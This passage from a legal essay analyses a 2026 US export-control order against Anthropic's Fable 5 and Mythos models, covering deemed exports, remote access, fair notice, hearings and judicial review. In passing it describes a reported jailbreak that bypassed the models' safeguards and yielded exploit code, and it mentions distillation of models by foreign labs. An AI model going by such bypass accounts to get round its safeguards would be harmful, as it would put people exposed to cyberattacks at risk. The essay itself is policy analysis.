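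Lutnick did state the required risk. According to the Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld, his letter warned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models or obtain them by diversion. The published accounts mention no facts supporting that warning. But "unacceptable risk" is a lenient standard, and BIS did not have to prove that such a user already had access. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding a factual basis. The reported concern that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would also support the finding if the group worked for the Chinese armed forces.

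The letter's breadth is much harder to defend. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use. The word "specific" also suggests that BIS should single out particular exports. The government could reply that limiting the order to certain countries would do little, since a GRU officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name. But the officer could just as easily pose as an American, and the letter did not restrict Americans. The government would also have to explain why Anthropic's own foreign employees posed a risk of diversion to military intelligence. Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 controls two weeks later.

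Section 744.22 also made it unlikely that Anthropic would get a licence. BIS reviews applications under that section "with a presumption of denial", and the applicant must supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. These rules make sense for selling equipment to the GRU, but an application from Anthropic to serve a hospital in Toronto would have faced the same presumption, even though there was no such user to describe.

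### An engineer in Toronto

Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and transfers within a country. Suppose a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a payroll program. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends back a corrected version. Did Anthropic export anything?

The model was not exported in the ordinary sense, because the weights stayed on the server and the engineer did not receive a copy of Anthropic's software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published several opinions on similar services. BIS (2009) advised that renting out computing power over the internet is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", and that the provider need not ask about customers' nationality. In 2011 BIS advised that a cloud company with foreign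 IT staff is not a "deemed exporter" of its customers' data, according to Nixon Peabody (2011).

The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned customers who used complete applications online without downloading them. BIS again found no export of software. Anthropic could reasonably rely on this opinion, although the match is imperfect. The company in the 2009 case could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the program, and the program produces new material. In 2014 BIS also left open whether technology might be exported, noting that "there may be export of technology in this context".

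Critics thought the 2014 opinion too literal. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that, for a foreigner, using Photoshop on a distant server is the same as using it on a local hard drive, apart from a slight lag. The engineer in Toronto similarly gets most of the benefit of Fable 5 without possessing it. This is a good argument for changing the law, but a weaker one about what the law was in June 2026, when BIS still had all three opinions on its website and cloud companies had relied on them for years.

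The corrected payroll program did reach Toronto, so the government might call the answer an export of technology. The 2018 Act, as quoted by Mayer Brown, defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, while the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". A corrected payroll program is unlikely to meet either definition for any sensitive item. The government would have a stronger claim if the engineer had asked for and received working attack code.

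If the engineer sends the same prompt while visiting Buffalo, nothing leaves the United States, so the government has to use the deemed-export rule. That rule covers only the release of technology or source code, the version of a program that people write and read. It excludes object code, the version a machine runs. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, so "merely seeing an item briefly" may not qualify and "potential access" does not. The engineer sees an answer on a screen but none of the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release.

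The government could point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this. But the rule excludes object code, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. Distillation would be a better reason to restrict suspicious bulk use than to stop one engineer from repairing a payroll program.

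Congress was already considering a bill to close this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities BIS can control. It defines this as a foreign person's use of an item through a network from a different location, if the Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would also add the term to the paragraph on informing people individually that they need a licence. If the Secretary made the required determination, the bill would cover the engineer in Toronto.

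The Senate sponsors introduced their version because the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access", according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office. On 25 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were in force, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to close the "loophole" (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

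A pending bill is only modest evidence of what an older statute means, since legislators sometimes act just to remove doubt. This bill's supporters were mostly thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips online. But BIS had read its own powers the same way since 2009. Anthropic has the better argument that an ordinary answer to a customer in Toronto is not an export.

### A foreign employee who handles the weights

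The government has a stronger case if the same engineer moves to San Francisco on a work visa, joins Anthropic and opens the file containing Fable 5's weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without Anthropic. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release. If so, Anthropic would have made a deemed export to Canada. BIS had no list entry for weights at the time, because the Trump administration had abandoned a Biden-era rule that created one, but an is-informed letter can cover an unlisted item.

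Model weights may not count as technology under the regulations. They resemble object code, since people cannot read them and a machine runs them, and a judge who classified them that way might find no deemed export. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, when the drafters could hardly have had systems like Fable 5 in mind.

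An employee's job also matters. Someone who is allowed to open the weights file but never does has only potential access, and someone who uses Fable 5 to draft emails is in much the same position as a customer. A restriction on weights could keep some foreign researchers from their work, perhaps including people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. It would not justify taking the model away from customers, who never receive the weights.

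### The government's best reading

Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible and outlined an argument that could support the whole order. It starts with the model's weights, which are technology subject to the regulations. Some of the model's outputs may be technology too, because instructions for attacking a network could be information needed to develop or use cyberattack tools. These outputs reach the user, so the government would not have to show that the user had received the model itself. If the safeguards might fail, nobody can tell in advance which prompt will produce a forbidden answer, so BIS could block all foreign use as a precaution.

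This argument is more persuasive than the claim that every answer is an export. It is consistent with the 2014 opinion, in which BIS acknowledged that technology might cross the border through a cloud service, and the Amazon bypass did produce one piece of exploit code. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, writing as an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive because the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical dispute later. Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a government cannot take back a capability that has already spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

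But in his letter, Lutnick restricted the models themselves, and according to Mayer Brown he did not identify any controlled item that their outputs would help someone develop, produce or use. The chance that a future answer will contain controlled information also looks much like the "potential access" that BIS said in 2016 was not a release. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS act on an unacceptable risk of diversion, but it does not let BIS treat something as an export just because the risk is high.

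The case for a precautionary ban also depends on how much danger the model adds. Hoefer distinguishes controls based on what a model newly makes possible from controls based on any sensitive capability, even a widely available one. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results is a strong reply under the first approach but nearly irrelevant under the second. Section 4817 is closer to the first approach because it requires agencies to consider foreign development and whether a control would work. Under Section 744.22, only the risk of military-intelligence use matters, which gives officials more freedom.

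Commerce could have chosen a provision that fits online services better. Section 744.6 restricts certain help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, and BIS warned in its 2009 opinion that the section can apply to a service that is not an export. Using it would have avoided the hardest question about Fable 5, which is whether giving access to the model counts as an export. But Commerce would still have needed a link to one of the prohibited activities, so the section could not have supported a ban on all foreigners. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical limits in a temporary category of its control list, called 0Y521, so that every developer would know which models concerned the government.

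No court has ruled on these objections. Anthropic negotiated with Commerce instead of suing over the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, raised several of the objections in a lawsuit filed on 23 June but has not obtained a ruling on them. BIS can therefore rely on the same reading of the law in a letter to another developer, and that developer would have no judgment to cite in reply.

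## What notice, reasons and hearing a company is owed

Even if export-control law allowed Commerce to restrict Fable 5, the Constitution limited how it could do so. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving people or companies of liberty or property without due process of law. Congress exempted export controls from much of the Administrative Procedure Act, but it cannot exempt them from the Fifth Amendment. Due process requires that a company be able to find out the standard before it acts and have a chance to contest the facts officials hold against it. Anthropic could complain on both grounds in June, but its complaint about the chance to contest the facts is much stronger.

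In a law-firm blog post that month, Burnside predicted that the order would "almost certainly" face a due process challenge. Anthropic did not bring one, and no court has ruled on the point.

### The fair-notice argument

A company in Anthropic's position could argue as follows:

1. The government may penalise a company only under a standard that the company could have known beforehand.
2. No published standard required Anthropic to withdraw a model when officials asked, or told it what kind of jailbreak would cost it its foreign customers.
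3. Officials did not give Anthropic such a standard in private either, at least not in time.
4. The order of 12 June was a penalty.
5. The government therefore penalised Anthropic unfairly.

It is easy to leave out the fourth premise, because the order plainly hurt Anthropic, but the argument fails without it.

A Cato Institute commentary similarly argued that, under the rule of law, people should be able to know the rules that govern them and adjust their conduct beforehand. A few scholars had warned that the government might use export controls against AI models, but the commentary argued that developers had not planned for this, even though they had often met officials to discuss cyber risks.

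### Three cases on fair notice

The Supreme Court's main modern statement of the rule is Justice Kennedy's opinion in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012). Federal law prohibits indecent broadcasts. Under its 2001 guidance, the Commission looked closely at whether a programme dwelt on or repeated the offending material, so broadcasters had reason to think that one stray swear word was safe. Cher swore once during a live awards show in 2002, and another guest swore at the same event a year later. In 2003 ABC showed an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in a police drama. The Commission announced in 2004, in a different case, that even a fleeting expletive could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to all three earlier broadcasts and fined ABC and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million.

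The Court set aside the Commission's orders. The government had pointed to a 1960 statement that showing nudes on television might raise a serious legal question, but Kennedy found that one old, ambiguous sentence was not enough to support such a fine. The Commission had also excused 30 seconds of nude buttocks as "very brief".

Kennedy gave two reasons for requiring fair notice. Companies need to know what the law requires so that they can comply, and officials need precise standards so that they do not enforce the law arbitrarily. He also explained that a rule is vague when nobody can tell which fact must be proved, not when that fact is merely hard to prove. A requirement to show "seriousness" is vague in this sense because a developer doesn't know what to test. A ban on releasing any model that writes working attacks on previously unknown software flaws would not be. Developers and officials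 might argue for weeks about whether a particular model could write such attacks, but they would know what had to be proved.

Fox involved speech, where courts demand clearer rules, but Kennedy wrote that a change this abrupt would have been unfair on any subject. He left the Commission free to apply its new policy to future broadcasts.

A dispute over toxic waste shows how the rule works when a regulation exists but is unclear. General Electric used a solvent to rinse old electrical transformers contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, and then burned the dirty solvent as the regulations required. In 1987 it began distilling the solvent first, then burning the concentrated waste and reusing the rest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that this disposal method was unapproved and fined the company $25,000. In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental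 Protection Agency* (1995), Judge Tatel accepted the agency's reading of its regulations but set aside the fine. He wrote that a company acting in good faith must be able to identify the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and other public statements. General Electric could not have done so. Even the EPA's staff disagreed about what the regulations required, since one regional office had told another firm that it could distil without further approval.

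Government testers had examined Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, nobody objected to the release date. The company could therefore hardly have been certain that another part of the government would find the launch unacceptable.

In the third case, Christopher v. SmithKline, an agency changed its position after decades of silence. Drug companies had long treated their sales representatives, about 90,000 people by then, as exempt from overtime pay, and the Labor Department had never taken action against the companies. In 2009 the department argued for the first time, in a brief for a lawsuit between other parties, that the representatives were not exempt. The Supreme Court (2012) refused to defer to this reading because it would have exposed companies to "potentially massive liability" for what they did before the department announced it. The Court reasoned that companies should follow an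 interpretation once an agency publishes it, but need not "divine the agency's interpretations in advance".

BIS is in a similar position on remote access, having advised since 2009 that using software over the internet is generally not an export of that software. If it had tried to fine Anthropic for serving foreign customers between 9 and 12 June, before Lutnick's letter arrived, the company would have had a strong defence under Christopher. But BIS did not try, and the letter applied only to exports after Anthropic received it.

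### Section 552(a)(1) and rules nobody published

Anthropic could also cite a statute, section 552(a)(1) of title 5 (part of the APA), which requires agencies to publish their procedural rules, general substantive rules and statements of general policy in the Federal Register. According to USLegal's *Publication of Notice*, which summarises the 1994 appeals decision New York Department of Social Services v. Shalala, nobody may be "adversely affected" by something an agency should have published and did not, except to the extent that the person had "actual and timely notice of the terms".

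According to *Federal Register Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a document filed with the Office of the Federal Register ordinarily counts as notice to everyone it affects, including people who never read it. Due process may still require more in an individual case. An agency that doesn't publish its policy can't rely on this rule and has to show that it told the particular company.

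The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the public comment requirement, but not from section 552. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore still has to publish its general policies.

Section 552(a)(1) does not require an agency to publish individual decisions, and a letter about two named models is an individual decision. Anthropic would have to show that officials were applying an undisclosed general policy. The best evidence is an official's statement to Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. That would be a general policy if an agency had adopted it, but an anonymous remark made after the letter is weak evidence that one had. Section 552 also exempts properly classified material, which could include a capability threshold.

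### What officials told Anthropic, and when

Anthropic needs the third premise because the government can give fair notice privately. Tatel gave the example of an agency that tells a company it must get a permit for a process. If the company goes ahead without one, it cannot complain that it had no warning. But in April 1987 the EPA wrote to General Electric that distillation "may" require a permit and asked for more information. The letter did not tell the company to stop, and Tatel held that it was not notice.

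| What officials reportedly told Anthropic | When | What notice it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 would be a test case for the executive order | Before the launch | Officials would be watching, but the order itself was voluntary |
| No objection to the planned date | Before the launch | None, or some reason to think the release was acceptable |
| Fix the bypass or withdraw the models | By telephone on 12 June | What officials wanted, but not a law that required it |
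| Foreign access needs a licence | Lutnick's letter, 5:21 pm on 12 June | A binding requirement, if Commerce had the power to impose it |

The telephone calls on 12 June gave Anthropic actual notice of what officials expected, but notice alone cannot turn an expectation into law. The government's best argument is that Anthropic kept the models online for several hours after learning, by early afternoon, what officials wanted. This would matter if the company had already had a duty to obey. In Tatel's example, the agency tells the company about a permit requirement under an existing regulation. The officials who asked Anthropic to withdraw the models had no such regulation to cite until Lutnick signed his letter.

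### Making policy one case at a time

Government lawyers would say this puts far too much weight on rules. In SEC v. Chenery (1947), the managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising. No rule or earlier decision forbade this, and nobody had shown fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission still refused to let them profit like other shareholders, and limited them to their costs plus interest. The Supreme Court upheld the decision, reasoning that agencies cannot foresee every problem and so may largely choose between making a general rule and deciding case by case, even where the result has some effect on past conduct. It said courts should weigh the unfairness of that effect against the harm of letting the conduct stand.

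Chenery is a serious obstacle for Anthropic because under it an agency may set a standard in the first case it meets, without first writing a rule. Fable 5 was among the first models of its kind on general sale, and officials could reasonably say that they had no experience on which to base a rule.

Chenery lets an agency make policy in a single case, but with limits. In Christopher, the Supreme Court cited a 1974 precedent, NLRB v. Bell Aerospace, which suggested that an agency should not change its position in an individual case if doing so would bring fines or damages, or new liability for actions taken in good faith. Chenery also concerned a decision that the agency had explained at length. The Court had rejected the Commission's first decision in 1943 because the Commission's reasons did not support the result, and it judged the second only on the new reasons. An agency that makes policy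 in a single case is therefore supposed to explain that policy, whereas Lutnick's letter stated a finding of risk without explaining it.

### Was the licence requirement a penalty?

The argument is weakest at the fourth premise. Tatel wrote that if the EPA had "merely required GE to comply with its interpretation", the case would have been over. Regulators may impose new duties for the future, even expensive ones, and the company is protected by learning of them before it has to comply. Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need a licence from then on and threatened penalties only for violating that requirement. Anthropic complied the same evening and paid no fine.

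Courts count other harms besides fines as penalties. Tatel discussed earlier cases in which the Federal Communications Commission had dismissed radio station applications under unclear rules, and the court treated the lost application as a sanction. In Fox, the network had paid no fine for the two expletives, and the government promised never to use the findings against it. Kennedy ruled for the network anyway, because the Commission could still legally count past offences when setting a later fine and the findings could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers.

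This comparison would help Anthropic only a little, because the Commission had formally found that Fox broke the law, whereas Lutnick accused Anthropic of no violation in the published version of his letter. Unnamed officials did call the company reckless, but to reporters. Anthropic would do better to argue that officials issued the order because the company had refused what they asked. By one unnamed account, a fix or a pause would have averted the order, so it was at least partly a response to what Anthropic had already done. The government could answer that a safety order usually depends on whether the company has dealt with the danger itself, as when a health inspector protects customers by closing a restaurant whose owner will not fix the refrigerator.

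A court would probably accept that answer and treat the licence requirement as regulation. Fair notice would then protect Anthropic from punishment for what it did in the three days before the letter, but it would not invalidate the letter.

### Notice of a framework that only some firms have read

Officials briefed only some companies on the voluntary framework finished in August. The same questions would therefore arise if BIS later restricted a model because its developer had ignored the framework.

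A developer that attended the briefing would struggle to rely on section 552(a)(1), at least for any terms that officials explained clearly. But officials reportedly did not define the framework's main terms clearly, and a company cannot learn from a vague text what is expected of it. The developer also learned that the framework was voluntary, which suggests that it may decline to join and, if anything, gives it notice that BIS should not penalise it for staying out.

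A start-up that was not invited has had no notice. Press reports describe some of the terms, but they rely on unnamed sources and sometimes conflict, so they are a poor substitute for "actual and timely notice of the terms". If an agency has adopted the framework as a statement of general policy, and it is not classified, BIS could not lawfully use it against the start-up.

Officials could thus enforce the framework against the firms they briefed but not against the rest. They would therefore decide which firms were bound when they chose whom to invite, even if the arrangement seemed to favour small companies. The start-up would have a legal defence but could not plan around it, because it would not know what the defence protected it from, and most firms would probably prefer to know the rules.

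Kessler told Congress publicly in July that BIS had tools to limit the spread of models. This gave developers notice that the power exists, but he did not say which models BIS would restrict or what a developer could do to avoid restriction.

### Mathews, Ralls and the right to answer

The right to a hearing does not depend on whether the order was a penalty. It applies whenever the government takes away a protected interest, including for good reasons. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about a man who had lost his disability benefits without first getting an oral hearing. A court weighs three things:

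1. how important the private interest is;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much further safeguards would help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because he had been able to respond in writing and could get a full hearing later, so the test does not guarantee anything like a trial.

Its most relevant application is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014). In 2012 Ralls, a corporation owned by Chinese nationals, bought four American companies that planned wind farms near a naval site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that examines foreign purchases for security risks, reviewed the deal, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls knew about the review and could submit evidence, but nobody showed it the evidence against the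 deal. The court held that officials must tell an affected party about the official action, give it the unclassified evidence on which they relied, and let it rebut that evidence. Ropes & Gray (2014) quotes the court's conclusion that the order had deprived Ralls of "substantial property interests" without due process.

The ruling still lets the government withhold classified evidence, and the president need not disclose his thinking on sensitive security questions. The law firm Morgan Lewis added that officials might withhold unclassified documents covered by executive privilege, and that a company cannot use the decision to dispute the finding that it poses a threat. Gent (2016) objected even to this limited protection, arguing in the *Oregon Law Review* that the court had misapplied Mathews and raising the problem of over-classification. Officials who have to hand over whatever is unclassified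 have a reason to classify more.

Part of the ruling could help developers that stay out of the voluntary framework. Ralls had not asked CFIUS for approval before its purchase, but the regulations let companies choose whether to notify CFIUS, before or after buying. For that reason, the court did not treat Ralls as having given up its right to fair procedure, according to the national-security law site Lawfare. By the same reasoning, a developer that declines a voluntary review should keep its right to see the evidence if officials later restrict its model.

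### Did Anthropic lose any property?

The government would first argue that Anthropic had no protected interest to lose. In Buttfield v. Stranahan (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. If selling model access to a customer in Toronto is foreign trade, and Congress has let the Commerce Department restrict it, the company arguably had only a permission that the government could withdraw.

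Anthropic could reply that it lost more than future exports. It had contracts with paying customers and a working product that, by its own account, "hundreds of millions of people" were using. It could no longer let foreign employees in its own offices use that product. It also lost its American sales. The government would say that Anthropic chose to cut off its American customers, but Anthropic's reply is fairly good because it could not sort its users by nationality in an afternoon.

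The process a company is owed could depend on timing. A JD Supra analysis of Ralls stresses that the company already owned the wind farms when the review began, whereas most buyers notify CFIUS before they complete a deal. Anthropic's position resembles Ralls's because Fable 5 was already on sale. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 before its general launch, so it had less of a legally protected interest at stake. The law thus gives somewhat more protection to a developer that releases first than to one that consults the government and waits, although officials want to encourage the latter.

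### Weighing what happened on 12 June

If Anthropic did have a protected interest, the first Mathews factor favours it, since the order removed its newest product from the market. The second factor favours it more strongly. According to Anthropic, the government had provided "only" verbal evidence by that evening, and the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. If so, a short technical exchange before Lutnick signed anything could have been very useful, because Anthropic's engineers could have run the same prompts on other models, as they later did, and shown officials the results.

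Amodei argued Anthropic's case to senior officials that day, but a source on the company's side told Axios that they had already said they would impose the export rules. Ralls had also been able to argue its case to officials, and it won in court because it had to do so without seeing the evidence. Anthropic's lack of access to the evidence matters more than the 90-minute deadline, if officials set one, because the company could have responded better in 90 minutes with the evidence than in a week without it.

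Relying on Amazon's evidence also raised the risk of error, because Amazon sells its own AI models and might exaggerate a rival's faults. But Amazon was also an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, so its warning may have been more credible than most. Officials could have tested it by letting Anthropic respond. In Greene v. McElroy (1959), an engineer lost his security clearance and his job because of statements by informants he never met. The Supreme Court held that the government could not use such a procedure unless the president or Congress had clearly authorised it. Anthropic would not be entitled to cross-examine Andy Jassy before an emergency order, but Greene supports its claim to know what its accuser had reported.

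On the third factor, the government had a strong interest in speed. If the bypass opened up the abilities of Mythos, each hour of delay might have given someone time to attack a hospital or a power company. But officials could have emailed Amazon's report to Anthropic in a minute. Secrecy doesn't explain why they didn't send the report, because Anthropic soon shared a copy with an outside security expert, which it could hardly have done with a classified document. The NSA's assessment may well have been classified, and Anthropic had no right to that.

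Amazon had told Anthropic about the finding directly, and by the evening of 12 June Anthropic had seen a demonstration and a report that it "believed" to be the basis of the order. Officials could therefore argue that withholding the evidence made no difference. Anthropic would answer that it still had to guess what the charge was, and that nobody can properly rebut a charge that way.

Judge Lin's August ruling against the Pentagon also rested partly on a lack of fair procedure, so it would help Anthropic in a similar case about the June order. On balance, Anthropic has a good claim that officials should have given it the unclassified evidence. It is less clear whether they had to do so before the order took effect.

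### When the hearing can come afterwards

In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing later. The classic case is North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908). City inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a company's warehouse were rotten and told the company to hand them over for destruction. The company refused, and the inspectors stopped it from doing business until it gave in. The Supreme Court held that the city could seize dangerous food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover its losses if the food had been sound. The Court also said that closing the whole warehouse to obtain the barrels seemed arbitrary, but the company had not pressed that point.

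A court would very likely let Commerce rely on this rule. Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials who say that a cyber threat is urgent, and the order came about a day after Jassy's warning. Ralls helps Anthropic less here, because CFIUS had taken weeks over its review and the wind farms posed no imminent threat.

The exception only postpones the hearing. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut a dangerous mine immediately. The statute defined the kind of danger that justified closure and entitled the operator to a decision on temporary relief within five days. Lutnick's letter offered Anthropic nothing comparable. The company could apply for a licence, but it would then be seeking permission under the restriction, not challenging whether the restriction was justified.

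Officials negotiated with Anthropic and lifted the restrictions after 18 days. The Supreme Court accepted a longer wait in FDIC v. Mallen (1988), where a suspended bank president could have waited about 90 days for a hearing and a decision. Anthropic would therefore have little basis to complain about the length of the delay. Its better complaint is that it had no right to a hearing at any point. It had to rely on the officials who issued the order being willing to talk, with no deadline and nobody independent to decide.

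### The duty to give reasons

A company can use a hearing only if it knows what it has to answer. The APA normally requires an agency to state its grounds briefly when it denies a request, but Congress exempted export controls from that requirement, so a company in Anthropic's position has to rely on the Constitution.

The most useful precedent is a financial sanctions case, Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury (2012). The Treasury had frozen a charity's assets over alleged links to terrorism, but had told the charity only one of its three reasons. The federal appeals court that covers California held that withholding the other two violated due process. It also held that the Treasury should have looked for a way to make its use of secret evidence fairer, for example by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. The charity still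 lost on these points because the court concluded that better procedure would not have changed the outcome.

Lutnick gave Anthropic a legal conclusion without the facts behind it. He did not mention the bypass in any published part of the letter, although everyone involved seems to have understood that it was the cause. After Al Haramain, a court could well find this inadequate. Commerce could have described the type of bypass and the ability it exposed in a paragraph, without revealing how anyone had found it.

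Without reasons, Anthropic also had to work out for itself what would satisfy the government. Its retrained classifier turned out to be enough, but if officials were really worried about Chinese access or the next jailbreak, the company could have spent those weeks on the wrong problem. Just Security suggested in June that Commerce publish guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models might have the same weakness. Such guidance would have helped other developers as much as Anthropic.

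Giving reasons also carries risks for the government. An official who explains a security concern may reveal what the NSA can detect, or describe an unrepaired flaw to people who would exploit it. These risks are good grounds for telling Anthropic in confidence and waiting until the flaw is repaired to tell anyone else, but they don't explain why Anthropic itself was told so little.

### Why only Anthropic's models

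The Cato Institute commentary also argued that the government must treat like cases alike. Other developers offered models with advanced cyber abilities, so if those abilities justified the order, they should have received letters too. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to send them. Anthropic warned in its 12 June statement that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every model has some narrow jailbreak.

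An official told Axios that the administration did not view other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a jailbreak matters only if it gives access to sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so the same jailbreak could be trivial on GPT-5.5 and alarming on Fable 5.

This distinction is coherent and deals with Anthropic's warning about the whole industry. It also makes Anthropic's comparison with weaker models less relevant. But it also means that Amazon's report showed at most that the safeguards could fail, and did not demonstrate the danger that justified the order.

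Another weakness is that nobody had published the threshold. The official described it by reference to Anthropic's product, so in June it could apply to only one company. That may be innocent, since some developer has to cross any threshold first, but no outsider could check whether a rival's model fell just short or had passed it unnoticed. Officials could have run the same tests on the leading models and given each developer its own results in confidence.

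The administration's answer would probably be enough in court. In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue her village for demanding a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, when it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. A person singled out like this must show that officials had no rational basis for treating her differently from others in the same position. That is hard to prove, and the Court made it harder in Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture (2008). It gave the example of a police officer who stops one of many speeding drivers on a busy road. The driver cannot contest the ticket on the ground that others were speeding too. Commerce would need only a plausible reason for starting with Anthropic, and a gap in ability between Mythos and its rivals is one.

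Evidence of hostility could weaken that reason. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth celebrated the export order and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. But Hegseth did not run export controls, and his pleasure at the order doesn't show why Lutnick signed it.

The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials applied much the same expectation to both companies, which supports the administration's case. But OpenAI learned what officials wanted before its general launch and could plan around it, while Anthropic learned three days after its own launch. Part of that difference arose because Anthropic launched first. Officials could have avoided the rest by telling Anthropic before 9 June that a model above the Mythos bar would need their agreement.

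## What courts can review, and who can sue

No judge ruled on Anthropic's complaint about the missing evidence, partly because Anthropic didn't sue. A company that does sue has to show that officials did something a court can review, that no statute bars the court from hearing the case, that those officials caused its loss, and that the dispute is ongoing.

### What counts as final agency action

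The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets courts review final agency action, and the Supreme Court set out what makes an action final in Bennett v. Spear (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had advised that a federal irrigation project threatened two endangered species of fish and should keep more water in its reservoirs. Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts sued. The government argued that the agency running the project could ignore the advice. The Court held that an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision settles rights or duties or has legal consequences. The advice had legal consequences because the agency running the project was protected from liability for harming the fish only if it followed the advice.

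The couple in Sackett v. EPA (2012) had filled part of their Idaho lot with earth and rock to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency declared the lot a protected wetland, ordered them to restore it, and claimed it could seek up to $75,000 for each day they disobeyed. It was willing to talk informally but refused them a hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously let them sue at once. Justice Scalia wrote that Congress had not designed the Clean Water Act to allow "the strong-arming of regulated parties into 'voluntary compliance'" without judicial review.

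In Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes (2016), a company wanted to mine peat in Minnesota, and the Corps formally determined that federal law protected the site. The determination did not order the company to do anything, but the Supreme Court found it reviewable because the opposite determination would have protected the company from government enforcement for five years. The Court added that a decision is not provisional just because the agency can later change its mind.

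A telephone call will rarely pass this test. The officials who called Anthropic on 12 June were still deciding what to do, and their request had no legal force until Lutnick signed his letter. If the caller works in the White House, the company may not be dealing with an "agency", since the Supreme Court held in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992) that the APA does not cover the president. A company pressured this way is better off claiming coercion under the First Amendment, which does not require a final decision.

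OpenAI would have had much the same difficulty challenging the request to limit its launch of GPT-5.6, because it remained legally free to refuse. If the later "green light" had come with a promise not to impose export controls, OpenAI could have compared it to the five years of protection in Hawkes, but nobody has reported such a promise.

The unpublished framework is closer to reviewable. Officials finished it in August, and a voluntary document can still have legal consequences. In Appalachian Power v. EPA (2000), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reviewed a guidance document, despite its disclaimer, because the agency treated it as binding in practice. A developer could make that argument if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began sending is-informed letters to companies that stayed out of the framework. The developer would also need the framework's text, or testimony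 from somebody who had read it.

An is-informed letter is clearly final agency action. Lutnick's letter took effect immediately and carried a threat of penalties. Under Hawkes, the words "until further notice" would not have made it provisional.

### The exclusion in section 4821

Congress, however, removed export controls from the part of the APA that would let a company challenge such a letter. *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts "functions exercised" under the export-control statute from several APA sections. These include sections 701 to 706, which let people sue agencies and let judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or lack supporting evidence.

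| What officials did | Final agency action? | Does section 4821 block APA review? | Most promising claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | No | Probably not | Coercion, under the First Amendment |
| Request for a limited launch | Probably not | Probably not | Coercion, under the First Amendment |
| Unpublished framework | Not while companies can really decline | Probably not, since it comes from an executive order | APA review, if officials start enforcing it |
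| Is-informed letter | Yes | Yes | A constitutional claim or ultra vires review |

Officials therefore face little APA review whether they act informally or formally. Requests alone are usually not final action, and section 4821 applies if officials send a letter.

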